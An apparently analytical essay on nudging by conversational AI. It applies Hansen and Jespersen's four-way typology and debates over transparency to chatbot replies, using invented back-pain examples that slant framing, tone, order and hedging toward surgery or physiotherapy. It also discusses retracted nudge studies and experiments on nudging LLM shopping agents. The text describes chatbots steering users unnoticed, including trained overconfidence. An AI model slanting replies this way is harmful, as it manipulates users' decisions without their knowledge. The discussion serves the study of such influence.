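# Transparent and non-transparent nudges in conversational AI: which influences users can detect

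## When does a chatbot's reply count as a nudge?

A nudge is an attempt to influence what people do, in a predictable direction, without removing any option or making one noticeably harder or more expensive to choose. A canteen manager who moves the fruit to eye level and the cake to a lower shelf is nudging. Customers can still buy cake at the same price, but more of them will take fruit. The idea appeared in 2008 and comes from behavioral economics, which studies how people's choices depart from perfectly rational ones. British and American policy-makers took it up within a few years. Critics called it manipulation. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, replied that only some nudges are manipulative. They sorted nudges into four kinds, according to whether a nudge engages deliberate thought and whether the person nudged can work out its purpose and how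 it works.

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT questions they used to ask a doctor or a shop assistant. The order in which a reply presents information, its wording and its manner can each sway the reader. This influence is harder to notice than in a canteen, where anyone can look at the shelves, because a chatbot user sees only one of the replies that the same question might have produced.

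### Choice architecture and nudges

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a law scholar, introduced the term "nudge" in their book *Nudge* (2008). They based it on a broader concept, choice architecture, which is the way options are presented to the person choosing. Their examples of choice architects, the people who arrange the options, include ballot designers and doctors who describe alternative treatments to a patient. Chatbots play much the same role. According to an article from Bocconi University, AI assistants select and order what users see and structure the whole choice.

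Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. The word "economic" made the definition too broad. Read literally, it would count a 10,000-volt electric shock as a nudge, because the shock costs the victim no money. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch closed this gap in 2010 by ruling out appreciable burdens of any sort, including time, trouble and social sanctions. The original definition had also mostly listed what nudges are not, and Hausman and Welch added that nudges work by making use of flaws in people's decision-making.

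Hansen and Jespersen then made two changes. First, they replaced Hausman and Welch's word "choice" with "behavior", because some nudges influence people without involving what we would ordinarily call a choice. Canteen customers with smaller plates, for example, eat less because they fill the plate and finish it without deciding how much to eat. Second, they reserved the word "nudge" for influence that somebody intends. Thaler and Sunstein had argued that opposing nudges is pointless because no design is neutral (some dish has to come first). Hansen and Jespersen accept that every setting influences people somehow, but they remark that without the restriction to intended influence, one might as well justify killing on the ground that everyone dies eventually.

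### What falls outside the definition

Coercion and incentives are easy to rule out as nudges. An insurer that refuses to pay for surgery changes what the patient can afford, so the refusal is not a nudge, however gently it is worded.

It is harder to say whether information and argument count as nudges. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a philosophy center, contrasts two ways of getting a friend to save for retirement. You can work through the sums on compound interest with her, or you can change the default on her pension form and rely on her tendency to leave it alone. Only the second is a nudge in the usual sense. But Sunstein himself counts warnings and GPS directions as nudges. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff follow him in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging* (2015), and then have to divide nudges into those that trigger mental shortcuts, those that block them and those that merely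 inform. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, shows that Thaler and Sunstein's wording is broad enough to cover both a nephew who slips Valium into his rich uncle's dinner before asking for a loan and a teacher who offers voters a course in decision theory.

The broad definition is useless for chatbots because nearly everything they produce is information of some kind, so nearly every reply would qualify. Hansen's narrower definition, in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), works better. Under this definition, a nudge makes use of people's biases, habits and cognitive limits, and works independently of factual information and rational argument. Grundmann argues in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* that a nudge can target beliefs as well as actions, which matters for a product that people mostly use to find things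 out.

### Where a chatbot's habits come from

A language model learns how to reply in stages. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and it picks up common patterns, including which treatment writers tend to mention first. Next, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the raters like warmth and confidence, the model becomes warm and confident even on subjects they never reviewed. Developers also write guidelines for the model's behavior and train it to follow them. A trained behavior is a regular tendency that comes from this process rather than from the user's request. A system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and can quickly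 rewrite.

Any reply these stages produce has to present its content in some way. It must mention one treatment before the other. An 80% success rate is also a 20% failure rate, and a reply that gives both figures must still put one first. The reply must also have some tone, even if it is flat and clinical. A developer could randomize the order of options, which would remove any consistent lean across thousands of users, but each user would still read the options in one particular order.

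Whether a trained behavior counts as a nudge depends on whether the definition requires intention. If a private clinic's system prompt tells the model to favor surgery, the intention is clear. If the model recommends surgery too confidently because raters liked confident prose, nobody intended to influence patients, and Hansen and Jespersen's definition makes this accidental influence. Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* treats a nudge as a feature of an environment that enables a disposition to decide by a mental shortcut, with no mention of intention. A developer who discovers such a habit in a model and leaves it in place falls between the intended and accidental cases. Hansen and Jespersen required intention because they wanted someone to be responsible for the influence, and a developer who knowingly keeps the habit bears some responsibility. The user reads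 the same words in every case, so the question of whether users can detect the influence arises even when nobody intended it.

Researchers can easily instruct a model to steer people and measure the effect, and an article in ProMarket on AI shopping assistants draws partly on systems instructed this way. There is less evidence on trained habits that nobody requested. For example, computer scientists at UC San Diego found that language models' summaries of reviews changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases. An instructed model may steer people more strongly or more clumsily than a model acting on a trained habit, so results about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

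### Four features of a reply

Framing is the choice of wording or emphasis used to present the same facts. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the standard medical example, a 1982 study in which patients were much more likely to consent to a treatment when they heard its survival rate instead of its mortality rate. Ordering is the sequence in which options, or the points about them, appear. Tone is the emotional and social manner of a reply, such as its warmth, enthusiasm, formality or praise. Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty or reservation, such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure".

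Take a user who has had back pain for eight months. The doctor has offered surgery or a course of physiotherapy, and the user asks a chatbot which to choose. Here is an invented reply, with invented figures:

> You've put up with this for eight months, and you deserve some relief! Surgery helps with this problem. A year after the operation, 80 of every 100 patients have less pain, and 95 of every 100 get through it without a serious complication. Physiotherapy may perhaps help too, though after a year 40 of every 100 patients have no less pain than before.

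And here is another:

> Eight months is a long time, and you are wise to think this over before deciding. Physiotherapy helps with this problem. After a year, 60 of every 100 patients have less pain. Surgery may help too, though a year after the operation 20 of every 100 patients have no less pain, and 5 of every 100 suffer a serious complication.

The medical figures are the same in both. Neither reply contains a falsehood on the invented facts, and neither recommends a treatment. Suppose also that both sets of figures come from equally good trials, so that nothing in the evidence calls for more caution about one treatment than about the other. The differences are these:

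| Feature | First reply, leaning toward surgery | Second reply, leaning toward physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Surgery by its successes (80 and 95 in 100), physiotherapy by its failures (40 in 100) | Physiotherapy by its successes (60 in 100), surgery by its failures and complications (20 and 5 in 100) |
| Tone | Sympathy with a note of impatience | Praise for taking time |
| Ordering | Surgery first | Physiotherapy first |
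| Hedging | Surgery "helps", physiotherapy "may perhaps help" | Physiotherapy "helps", surgery "may perhaps help" |

Real replies are rarely this consistent. A chatbot might list surgery first but describe it by its complications, so that the order favors surgery and the description discourages it. To find out which feature influenced a patient's choice, a researcher would need to vary each one independently. Four features with two settings each would require sixteen versions of the reply.

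### Telling a nudge from an argument

Unlike the canteen shelf, which offers fruit without giving reasons to eat it, a chatbot constantly gives reasons, and in the replies above the same sentences also steer the user. For example, "80 of every 100 patients have less pain" is a good reason to consider surgery, but it also reflects a choice to mention the patients who improve rather than the 20 who don't.

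Hansen meets the same difficulty with reminders. A message about tomorrow's dental appointment states a fact the patient already knew. It gets the patient to the dentist by making the appointment salient at the right moment. Hansen therefore applies the word "nudge" to the part of the intervention that creates this salience, not to the whole message. He relies on a test from Thaler and Sunstein, who call the perfectly rational agents of economic theory "Econs". Under this test, a nudge is something that alters human behavior but that an Econ would ignore. An Econ with back pain would extract the figures from either reply and reach the same decision.

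Researchers can't run the test on real Econs, but it suggests a rule they can apply to text. They can keep a reply's content fixed, change only its presentation, and see whether the influence remains. The part that remains came from the content and counts as information or argument, while any part that disappears or reverses came from the presentation. Influence from presentation is a nudge if someone intended it and accidental if no one did.

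Often both the figures and their presentation will affect the choice. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients would choose surgery before reading anything, 70 after the first reply and 50 after the second. The midpoint of the two replies is 60, so the figures might account for 20 more patients choosing surgery, and the presentation for a further shift of 10 in either direction. This estimate assumes that the two replies are equally far from a neutral point, which no one can check directly because no neutral reply is available.

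The rule also depends on the content staying the same. A reply that omitted the complication rate would withhold information, which is a different and arguably worse fault. *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR* (2026), a paper on how doctors discuss decisions not to attempt resuscitation, likewise distinguishes fraudulent disclosure from nudging. Even when nothing is left out, readers may not accept that two wordings are equivalent. *Rethinking nudge* (Mongin and Cozic, 2018) raises this objection to framing experiments in general, noting that subjects may disagree with the experimenter, perhaps for serious reasons, about what counts as the same description. A patient could hear "20 of every 100 have no less pain" as a hint that some of the 20 got worse.

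In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy (2019) raises a deeper objection, denying that nudging bypasses reasoning and arguing that well-designed nudges give people reasons. On this view, a patient whose doctor mentions surgery first may sensibly take the order as a recommendation, in which case the order carries content. That seems right about many doctors, but it is less convincing when the order reflects no one's judgment. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a few votes even when officials have drawn the order by lot and so recommend no one. A chatbot may put surgery first because the evidence favors it or because surgery usually came first in its training text, and the user cannot tell which from the order alone.

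The rule is hardest to apply to hedges, because "may perhaps help" partly describes the strength of the evidence. If the physiotherapy trials had been small and badly run, the hedge in the first reply would have been honest information, and deleting it would have changed the content. The hedge counts as presentation in the example only because the two sets of trials were assumed to be equally good. In a real conversation, applying the rule to a hedge requires knowing how strong the evidence is, and a user who asks a chatbot about back pain usually doesn't know that.

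## What are the four kinds of nudge, and how are they told apart?

Hansen and Jespersen developed their scheme to answer the criticism that nudging works by manipulating people's choices. They split the criticism into two claims, that nudges always act on choices and that they always manipulate, and concluded that both are false. Some nudges change what people do without their making a choice, and some are too obvious to be called manipulation. Sorting nudges by whether they involve a choice and whether they are transparent gives four kinds.

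### Automatic and reflective thinking

The distinction between nudges that involve a choice and nudges that don't comes from dual-process theory, the view that people think in two ways. Automatic thinking (System 1) is fast, effortless and mostly unconscious, while reflective thinking (System 2) is slow, effortful and conscious. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the two systems in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

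Breathing involves both automatic and reflective thinking. It normally goes on by itself, but someone who passes a bad smell can decide to hold their breath. Even then, automatic thinking registers the smell and later signals that the air is clean. According to Hansen and Jespersen, reflective thinking always starts from what automatic thinking supplies, though automatic thinking can also run alone.

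Every nudge acts on automatic thinking, but only some also influence deliberation. A type 1 nudge changes behavior without involving deliberation. For example, when road planners narrow the side lines on a road, experienced drivers brake before they have time to notice the illusion. A type 2 nudge uses automatic thinking to influence what a person attends to or assumes when deliberating. In an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people choose between two programs against a deadly disease, and their preference depends on whether the programs are described in terms of lives saved or deaths. People do think about the decision, but the wording has already influenced what they think about.

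Hansen and Jespersen use the word "choice" only for the results of deliberation. By this definition, a driver who brakes in response to an illusion has not chosen to slow down, so the road planners influenced the driver's behavior without manipulating a choice.

### Why the publicity principle was not enough

Thaler and Sunstein had tried to address the remaining issue, manipulation, with the publicity principle, which they borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government to adopt any policy that it could not or would not defend in public. They argued that exposure of such a policy would embarrass the government, and that a government that hides its methods treats citizens as tools.

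Hansen and Jespersen found this demand for publicity too weak. An official may be willing to defend a policy if asked, but never mention it otherwise. Thaler and Sunstein's own discussion of subliminal advertising also shows the weakness. An advertiser could meet the demand by announcing in advance that it would flash hidden messages at viewers, but Thaler and Sunstein still object because such influence is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor".

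But a ban on all invisible influence would be too strict. It would rule out smaller plates in a canteen, a doctor's favorable wording for the treatment that suits the patient best, and the stripes on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago that make drivers feel they are speeding up as they approach a dangerous curve. It would also leave designers with no acceptable option. A canteen manager has to put the food somewhere and knows that its placement affects what people choose, so she must either neglect her customers' health or influence them invisibly.

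Hansen and Jespersen therefore used visibility to sort nudges rather than treating it as a condition that every nudge must meet. A nudge is transparent if the person nudged can reasonably be expected to work out both the intention behind it and the means used from the encounter itself. If the person can't work out one or both, the nudge is non-transparent. Transparency in this sense is close to what the philosopher Luc Bovens calls token transparency, the ability to spot the particular instance of a nudge.

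Critics who call nudging manipulative mean that it is underhanded or deceptive, but it is hard to deceive people who can see what you are doing. Bovens argued that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. Hansen and Jespersen reply that a sticker beside a light switch works because people see it, and *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* cites experiments in which nudges worked as well with an explanation as without one.

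### The four kinds and what designers owe people

The standard example of a transparent type 2 nudge is a picture of a fly inside a urinal. The fly catches a man's eye, he notices what he is doing, and he decides to aim. Hansen and Jespersen concede that this account has not been tested with brain scans. The man can easily tell that somebody put the fly there to make him aim, and he can aim elsewhere if he resents it. "Look right" painted on a London street works the same way, as do calorie counts on a menu and a policy that requires applicants for a driver's license to answer "yes", "no" or "undecided" to organ donation. With these nudges, people remain responsible for their own decisions, and the designer is responsible only for mildly disturbing them.

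Calming music during boarding is a transparent type 1 nudge. Passengers relax without deciding to, and anyone who thinks about it knows why the airline is playing the music. Knowing this doesn't stop the effect, so Hansen and Jespersen hold the designer fully responsible for it, including any side effects. The designer must also be ready to defend the nudge publicly, as the publicity principle requires, and give people an easy way to complain. Hansen and Jespersen give the example of Philadelphia, where planners put illusions of speed bumps on half a mile of road. A month later the average speed had fallen from 38 to 23 miles an hour. The planners would also be responsible if local drivers learned to ignore the fake bumps and then ignored real ones.

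Smaller plates are a non-transparent type 1 nudge, because diners can't tell from the plate that anyone is trying to make them eat less. An employer who shrinks the plates needs to do more than be ready to answer questions, since nobody will think to ask. The employer should tell the staff what has changed and why, so that an employee who starts snacking between meals can make the connection. Hansen and Jespersen suggest that designers of such nudges should possibly also get people's consent, at least to the general practice.

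The framing of medical risks is Hansen and Jespersen's standard case of a non-transparent type 2 nudge. A doctor describes two treatments in a way that favors one, and the patient reasons to a decision from the associations the wording evokes. Only "very cautious or suspicious people" would notice. Hansen and Jespersen object most strongly to this kind of nudge, because the patient has deliberated and so is responsible for a decision that the doctor steered. In their view, telling the public that doctors do this would not make it acceptable. They think designers should refrain unless the individual agrees to the particular instance, with a possible exception for enforcing important laws that protect other people. This rule comes close to a ban, because asking a patient to agree to a particular slanted description would normally reveal the slant.

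A doctor has to describe the treatments in some way, but Hansen and Jespersen distinguish wording that pushes a patient toward one treatment from wording that respects the reasons for leaving the decision to the patient. They cite ballot papers that list candidates in random order as evidence that roughly neutral presentation is possible.

Chatbots could use all four kinds:

| Kind of nudge | Hansen and Jespersen's label | Chatbot example |
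|---|---|---|
| Transparent type 2 | Transparent facilitation of consistent choice | "Before you decide, which matters more to you, quick relief or avoiding an operation?" |
| Transparent type 1 | Transparent influence (technical manipulation) of behavior | A red warning symbol that draws the eye to a line about a dangerous dose |
| Non-transparent type 2 | Manipulation of choice | A reply that describes surgery by its successes and physiotherapy by its failures |
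| Non-transparent type 1 | Non-transparent manipulation of behavior | A friendly question at the end of every reply, which keeps the user typing out of habit |

"Technical manipulation" here means only that the designer reliably causes an effect, with no suggestion of trickery.

### Retracted and failed studies

Some of the research behind these examples has not held up. Hansen and Jespersen base several of their examples of non-transparent type 1 nudges on work by Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University. They report his findings that people took and ate 22% fewer calories from 10-inch plates than from 12-inch ones, and that people whose soup bowls secretly refilled ate 73% more.

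In September 2018, three American Medical Association journals retracted six of Wansink's papers after Cornell said it could not vouch for the studies' validity, according to The Scientist's *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*. The university also found that Wansink had committed misconduct, including misreporting data. He admitted mistakes and poor record-keeping but denied fraud, according to Retraction Watch's *The Top 10 Retractions of 2018*. One of the retracted papers, Wansink and Cheney's *Super Bowls* (2005), was about serving bowl size. Hansen and Jespersen did not cite it. They took their plate and soup examples from a review Wansink published in 2004, so each finding needs to be checked separately.

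Lopez and colleagues replicated the soup finding in 2024, though with a smaller effect. Wansink's original experiment, *Bottomless bowls* (2005), had 54 participants. In the preregistered replication, people with refilling bowls ate 32% more, according to FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

The evidence for smaller plates is weaker. *Plate size and food consumption*, a preregistered trial from 2019, gave 134 adults lunch on either large or small plates. The large-plate group ate an average of 19 calories more, a difference of 3%, with an uncertainty range from about 77 fewer to 115 more. In a later laboratory study, *Size and shape of plates and size of wine glasses and bottles*, people did serve themselves more food on larger plates. Both results can be true if people with small plates go back for more. A 2021 review, *Impact of Portion Control Tools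 on Portion Size Awareness, Choice and Intake*, found that smaller plates alone did not consistently reduce eating, and that several of the favorable studies of small bowls came from Cornell.

A researcher who worked on a meta-analysis of plate sizes argues in The Conversation's *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false* that other teams have replicated many of Wansink's results, including some of the retracted ones. The soup study supports the general point. But the canteen example depends on plate size, and the best-controlled trial of plate size found almost no effect.

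Hansen and Jespersen count putting the signature at the top of a tax form, to make people more honest, as a transparent type 2 nudge. A 2012 paper reported that this worked. *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End* (2020), by Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, found no effect in five related experiments or in a large preregistered repeat of one of the original experiments. Five of the 2012 paper's authors also worked on the 2020 paper. The journal retracted the 2012 paper over concerns that someone had fabricated data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

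These failures don't refute the scheme, because Hansen and Jespersen define a nudge as an attempt at influence. A signature box that makes nobody more honest still belongs in the table. But they do weaken the evidence about what people notice, since Hansen and Jespersen relied on Wansink for the claim that diners rarely notice such influences and tend not to believe they were influenced when told. They didn't test whether people could see through any of the examples, so every placement, including that of framing, is their judgment of what a person could reasonably be expected to work out.

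### Is the line between the two types too sharp?

Pelle Hansen (2017) conceded part of this criticism in notes for a round table in Paris. He wrote that dividing choices from other behavior "runs the danger of simplifying too much", though he still thought the division useful for ethics.

Saghai (2013) describes mental processes that don't fit neatly into either automatic or deliberate thinking. A cyclist riding on autopilot suddenly notices something unusual on the road and starts to think. Some process must have been comparing her automatic riding with her goals, and it triggered deliberation when the two no longer matched. That monitoring may be conscious or unconscious. If people monitor their habits in this way, a type 1 nudge stays type 1 only while nothing seems wrong. For example, a diner trying to gain weight may realize that a small plate is too small and deliberately decide how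 much to eat.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify some nudges. Hansen and Jespersen class disturbing pictures on cigarette packs as type 2, because the pictures draw attention to the consequences of smoking. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano et al., 2023) uses the same pictures as an example of a nudge to fast thinking, because they work through fear. Hansen and Jespersen themselves list anchoring, in which an initial number or suggestion pulls later judgments toward it, under both type 1 and type 2. It is type 2 when a person's social security number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and type 1 when an announcement overstates the expected wait so that people are pleased when it ends early.

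A nudge's type also doesn't reliably predict how strongly it will affect a given person. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes the human evidence as contested. Some experimenters find that people's ability and disposition affect their response to nudges, while Van Gestel and colleagues found in 2021 that people were similarly nudgeable whichever system of thinking was engaged.

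Hansen and Jespersen have a reasonable defense. They never claimed that the two kinds of thinking operate separately, and they admit that some nudges fall into grey zones or change category over time. They need the distinction mainly to settle who is responsible for an outcome. For that, it matters whether the diner decided how much to eat, which one can often judge without knowing whether the brain has two separate systems.

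### Can an automatic response be a response to reasons?

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Neil Levy raises the more radical objection that nudges can give people reasons. His objection rests on the claim that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to an automatic mental mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind.

Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017) counts such a mechanism as a proper part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. Weighing testimony by its source meets this standard. For example, most people believe a doctor over a stranger on a medical question without stopping to think, and they are right to. On this view, "manipulation of choice" is too harsh a label for some nudges that influence deliberation unnoticed, because people may be responding sensibly to a good reason.

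Geoff Keeling objected that such nudges fail to respect people's autonomy. Levy (2017) answered in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling had shown at most that these nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. Parmer accepts that a nudged person can reason well, since many mental shortcuts are good rules and people can drop them when they see a better way to reason. But designers can then count on people to reason their way to the outcome the designers want. A clinic that knows patients treat the first option as the recommended one can put the most profitable treatment first.

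Levy also acknowledges that a mechanism may help only in the domain for which it is designed, which matters for chatbots. A listener who gives more weight to a confident doctor may be using a sound rule, if doctors tend to sound confident when they know the answer. But raters may have rewarded a chatbot for sounding confident on every subject, in which case the same rule misleads. Whether a cue passes Levy's test therefore depends on how well it tracks the truth in a chatbot's replies, which could differ between models and topics. Even a nudge that gives a good reason may not be transparent, because people can respond to a reason without noticing it and may be unable to work out the nudge's purpose and means.

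### Fast and slow thinking in AI research

Researchers have applied the two-systems distinction to AI in two ways. Ganapini and colleagues propose a system that nudges people toward different kinds of thinking by changing when it gives advice. To encourage fast thinking, the system shows its recommendation before the person has formed a view, relying on anchoring. To encourage slow thinking, it shows its recommendation after the person has decided, so that they have to compare it with their own choice. It can also ask whether the person wants a recommendation, which makes them consider how confident they are. In an online shop, the system could put a product in the customer's cart, suggest an alternative to their choice, or ask whether they would like to see alternatives. It would nudge fast thinking only when its confidence was high and it had a better record than people on similar problems.

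This is a design proposal and includes no experiment on whether people respond as intended. It does show that an ordinary chatbot already has a timing policy, which is to answer as soon as the user asks, often before the user has formed an opinion. By Ganapini and colleagues' reasoning, this timing alone encourages people to accept the answer.

The other line of work tests nudges on AI agents. Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 AI shopping agents, built on six language models, choose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated grocery store. In some runs the store preselected one product, which the researchers treat as a type 1 nudge. In others, one product carried a label claiming the highest customer satisfaction, which they treat as type 2. Without a nudge, agents picked the target product about half the time. With reasoning off, 92% kept the preselected product, and with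 reasoning set high, 86% did. Between the same two settings, the share choosing the labeled product rose slightly, from 96% to 98%.

Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, then ran a version of the experiment with three models that pick an option without generating text, which their developers call "System One" models. These models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices and followed the label in 75% to 96%.

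The researchers read both results as support for the dual-process view that more deliberation weakens type 1 nudges and strengthens type 2 nudges, but the results fit that view less closely than they suggest. Even with reasoning off, the agents in the earlier experiment followed the label more often than the default, which one would not expect of purely automatic thinkers. Each study also tested only one nudge of each type, so the difference may be specific to defaults and labels. The label may not even be a nudge under Hansen's narrower definition, because a satisfaction rating is information that a perfectly rational shopper with little else to go on would also use.

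The shop designs in these experiments were deliberate, but nobody told the agents to follow them, so their tendency to do so comes from training. This could affect people who delegate their shopping, because they see only the finished basket and not the preselection that filled it. None of this work tests whether people notice habits of framing, tone, ordering or hedging in a chatbot's replies.

### Does reading make every chatbot nudge type 2?

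A chatbot's reply can influence users automatically, even though they have to pay attention to read it. Hansen and Jespersen give the example of the sentence "you are now breathing manually", which makes readers take over their own breathing. They class it as a transparent type 1 nudge. Readers have to understand the sentence, but they don't have to deliberate for it to work.

Hansen's 2017 notes help explain this. In dual-process theory, an "automatic" response is unintended, but the person may still be aware of it. For example, people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without meaning to, but someone who knows about this habit can sometimes notice it and reject the answer. Reading plausibly works in a similar way. A fluent reader doesn't decide to feel encouraged by "you deserve some relief!" but can notice the encouragement and discount it.

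Whether a chatbot nudge is type 1 or type 2 therefore depends on what the user does after reading. Someone choosing between surgery and physiotherapy will compare them, so framing, tone, order and hedges that affect the comparison are type 2 nudges. If someone asks for five hotels near a station and books the first without comparing them, the order of the list is a type 1 nudge. The same order would be a type 2 nudge for a traveler who read all five entries but favored the first when unsure.

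On questions that people think over, such as medical and financial decisions, most chatbot nudges will therefore be type 2. Their share of all chatbot use is less clear, since much of that use consists of small requests that nobody deliberates about. Transparency makes the largest difference to Hansen and Jespersen's verdict when a nudge is type 2. They regard transparent type 2 nudges, such as a question about the user's priorities, as the least objectionable of the four kinds, and non-transparent ones, such as a slanted account of the risks, as the worst.

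## What must a person be able to see for a nudge to count as transparent?

Hansen and Jespersen require that a person be able to work out both the intention behind a transparent nudge and the means it uses. A chatbot user may notice the wording of a reply without knowing the reason for it, or guess the reason without realizing that the wording has changed their mind.

### Feature, purpose and effect

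De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish three kinds of fact about a nudge. In a canteen that displays healthy food at eye level, the food's position is a fact about the environment, and its possible influence on what diners choose is a fact about effects. The third fact is that somebody, knowing this, put it there to influence them. In a chatbot's reply, the corresponding things to see are the feature, its effect on the reader's judgment and the purpose behind it.

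In the reply about back pain that leans toward surgery, any reader can see that surgery comes first, but may not attach any importance to the order. A patient using a private clinic's chatbot correctly suspects that the clinic wants to sell operations. He looks for a recommendation and finds none, but doesn't notice that the reply reports how often surgery succeeds and how often physiotherapy fails. Another patient is keener on surgery after reading the reply and suspects that it swayed her, but can't identify the words that did so.

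A nudge's effect is probably the hardest part to see. A patient may know that people tend to favor the first option on a list, see that surgery is first, guess why, and still believe that only the figures influenced him. He can't check, because he has already read the reply in one order and can't know how he would have reacted to the other. *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2019) cites research in which people underestimated how much social norms influenced their own behavior.

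Hansen and Jespersen's definition doesn't require people to recognize a nudge's effect on themselves. Hansen's 2017 notes add the requirement that people can also infer who is behind the nudge. With a chatbot, that could be the developer or the company that wrote the system prompt. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) lists other possible meanings of transparency, such as understanding why the nudger chose this nudge over some other measure. Fewer nudges will count as transparent under a definition that includes more of these requirements.

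People can also resist a nudge without seeing any of this. De Marco and Douglas describe Jacob, an office worker who has avoided unhealthy food for years. His boss orders the canteen to put unhealthy snacks at eye level, and Jacob looks past them for something healthier, unaware that the placement could influence anyone. One might object that Jacob had nothing to resist if he felt no temptation, so De Marco and Douglas add Liliana, who is also unaware of the nudge but is tempted, reminds herself of her diet and leaves the snack behind. Their argument works for a patient who has already ruled out an operation. But people often ask a chatbot for advice because they haven't made up their minds, so they have no settled preference to help them resist a nudge.

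### Type, token and "in principle" transparency

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, imagines a government that fights obesity by splicing subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television program. Announcing the practice would achieve type transparency, because citizens would know what kind of technique is in use. A canteen could also announce how it places food, so type transparency can't explain why the hidden pictures seem worse. Bovens attributes the difference to token transparency, which means that people can spot the particular instance of a nudge. A diner can see that the fruit comes first, but a viewer can't see the carrot-eaters without special equipment.

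Bovens asked only for token transparency in principle, meaning that "a watchful person" should be able to identify the intention behind any particular nudge and raise the alarm. He did not demand a sign beside every dish, because he thought that nudges work best unnoticed. Detection by experts with equipment would not be enough, because even if a majority had voted for a government that nudges, he wanted members of the minority to be able to unmask any instance themselves. Otherwise, a government allowed to flash images of carrots at viewers could start flashing advertisements for its own re-election.

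In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) holds that a watchful person should be able to detect a nudge with "not unreasonable effort and understanding", and points out that most other policies meet no higher standard. European shoppers can't tell from the vegetables on sale how subsidies and tariffs have affected their choice, though they could find out. Similarly, someone who has learned that canteens arrange food to influence diners can infer that the canteen in front of them may be doing it. Schmidt adds that framing may be harder to spot than most nudges, and that private companies' nudges typically fail his standard. Both reservations apply to chatbots, which mostly belong to private companies and can't avoid framing.

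### How watchful can ordinary people be?

Ivanković and Engelen complain that neither Bovens nor Schmidt fully explains what watchfulness involves, and they compare four possibilities. One is to allow only nudges that an average person would notice without training, which would rule out many useful ones. Another is to train everybody to notice nearly all nudges, but that would take enormous effort, might not work against framing, and would use up attention that people need for other decisions. A third is to leave the watching to experts, but citizens would then depend on the experts to tell them what was going on.

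They defend a fourth possibility, which they call democratic. People need not notice every nudge, but they should be able to become watchful when one pushes them somewhere they don't want to go. This requires basic education about mental shortcuts and a public register of the nudges a government uses. Citizens must also debate the aims of those nudges, and each field needs enough experts to expose unannounced ones.

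Even this may ask too much of ordinary people. A register helps only those who consult it, and people who disagree with most of a society's nudges must do most of the watching. Ivanković and Engelen accept that dissenters carry a heavier burden, but reply that no neutral arrangement would spread it equally. They also deny that watchful people must always be on guard. Following Saghai, they argue that people with strong preferences tend to notice influences that go against those preferences. This reply does little for the undecided patient. Ivanković and Engelen also concede that even educated citizens with a register may fail to detect a doctor's framing and may need help from experts.

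Ivanković and Engelen worry about "nudge stacking", where people face too many nudges to keep track of, and would let citizens limit the number. Chatbots make keeping track harder because a single reply combines framing, tone, order and hedging, and some people read dozens a day.

Users also get less chance to learn from experience. A fake pothole painted on a road may slow a driver once, but the driver then sees that it is only paint and can ignore it next time. Ivanković and Engelen call such nudges ex post transparent because people notice them only after they have worked. A patient who chooses surgery after reading a slanted reply makes no such discovery. Ivanković and Engelen also think that noticing afterwards is too late for weighty decisions such as buying a house, and having surgery is surely another.

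Software could do some of the monitoring for users. *Safety Nudges* (2026) explores on-screen prompts, which could, for example, flag an unusually confident, persuasive or agreeable reply. Users would then have to trust whoever decided what triggers a prompt.

### Objective and subjective transparency

Michaelsen distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a nudge is transparent. The objective way is to judge from the nudge's features, as Hansen and Jespersen did when they filled in their four categories. The subjective way is to test whether people actually identify the nudge. The two methods can give different results. Researchers often describe preselected options as non-transparent, yet 71% of students noticed the preselection in one experiment that Michaelsen reviews, while only about a third of participants did in two others.

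Bovens's standard falls between the two accounts because it concerns what a sufficiently attentive and informed person could notice, whether or not anyone does. Hansen's 2017 notes are closer to the subjective side, since they treat transparency as an empirical matter that varies with people's competence. The same slanted reply could then be transparent to a statistician but not to her neighbor. Zinke-Wehlmann's (2026) review of 28 studies, *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, similarly reports that people interpret the same design features differently, and that only some people perceive deception.

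Subjective transparency is also difficult to measure. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people may be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Michaelsen suspects that online experiments make the design of a choice unusually conspicuous because they present it in isolation. What participants noticed also matters, because someone who sees that a box is already ticked may not know why, or may feel sure that it made no difference.

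### Does the standard fit generated text?

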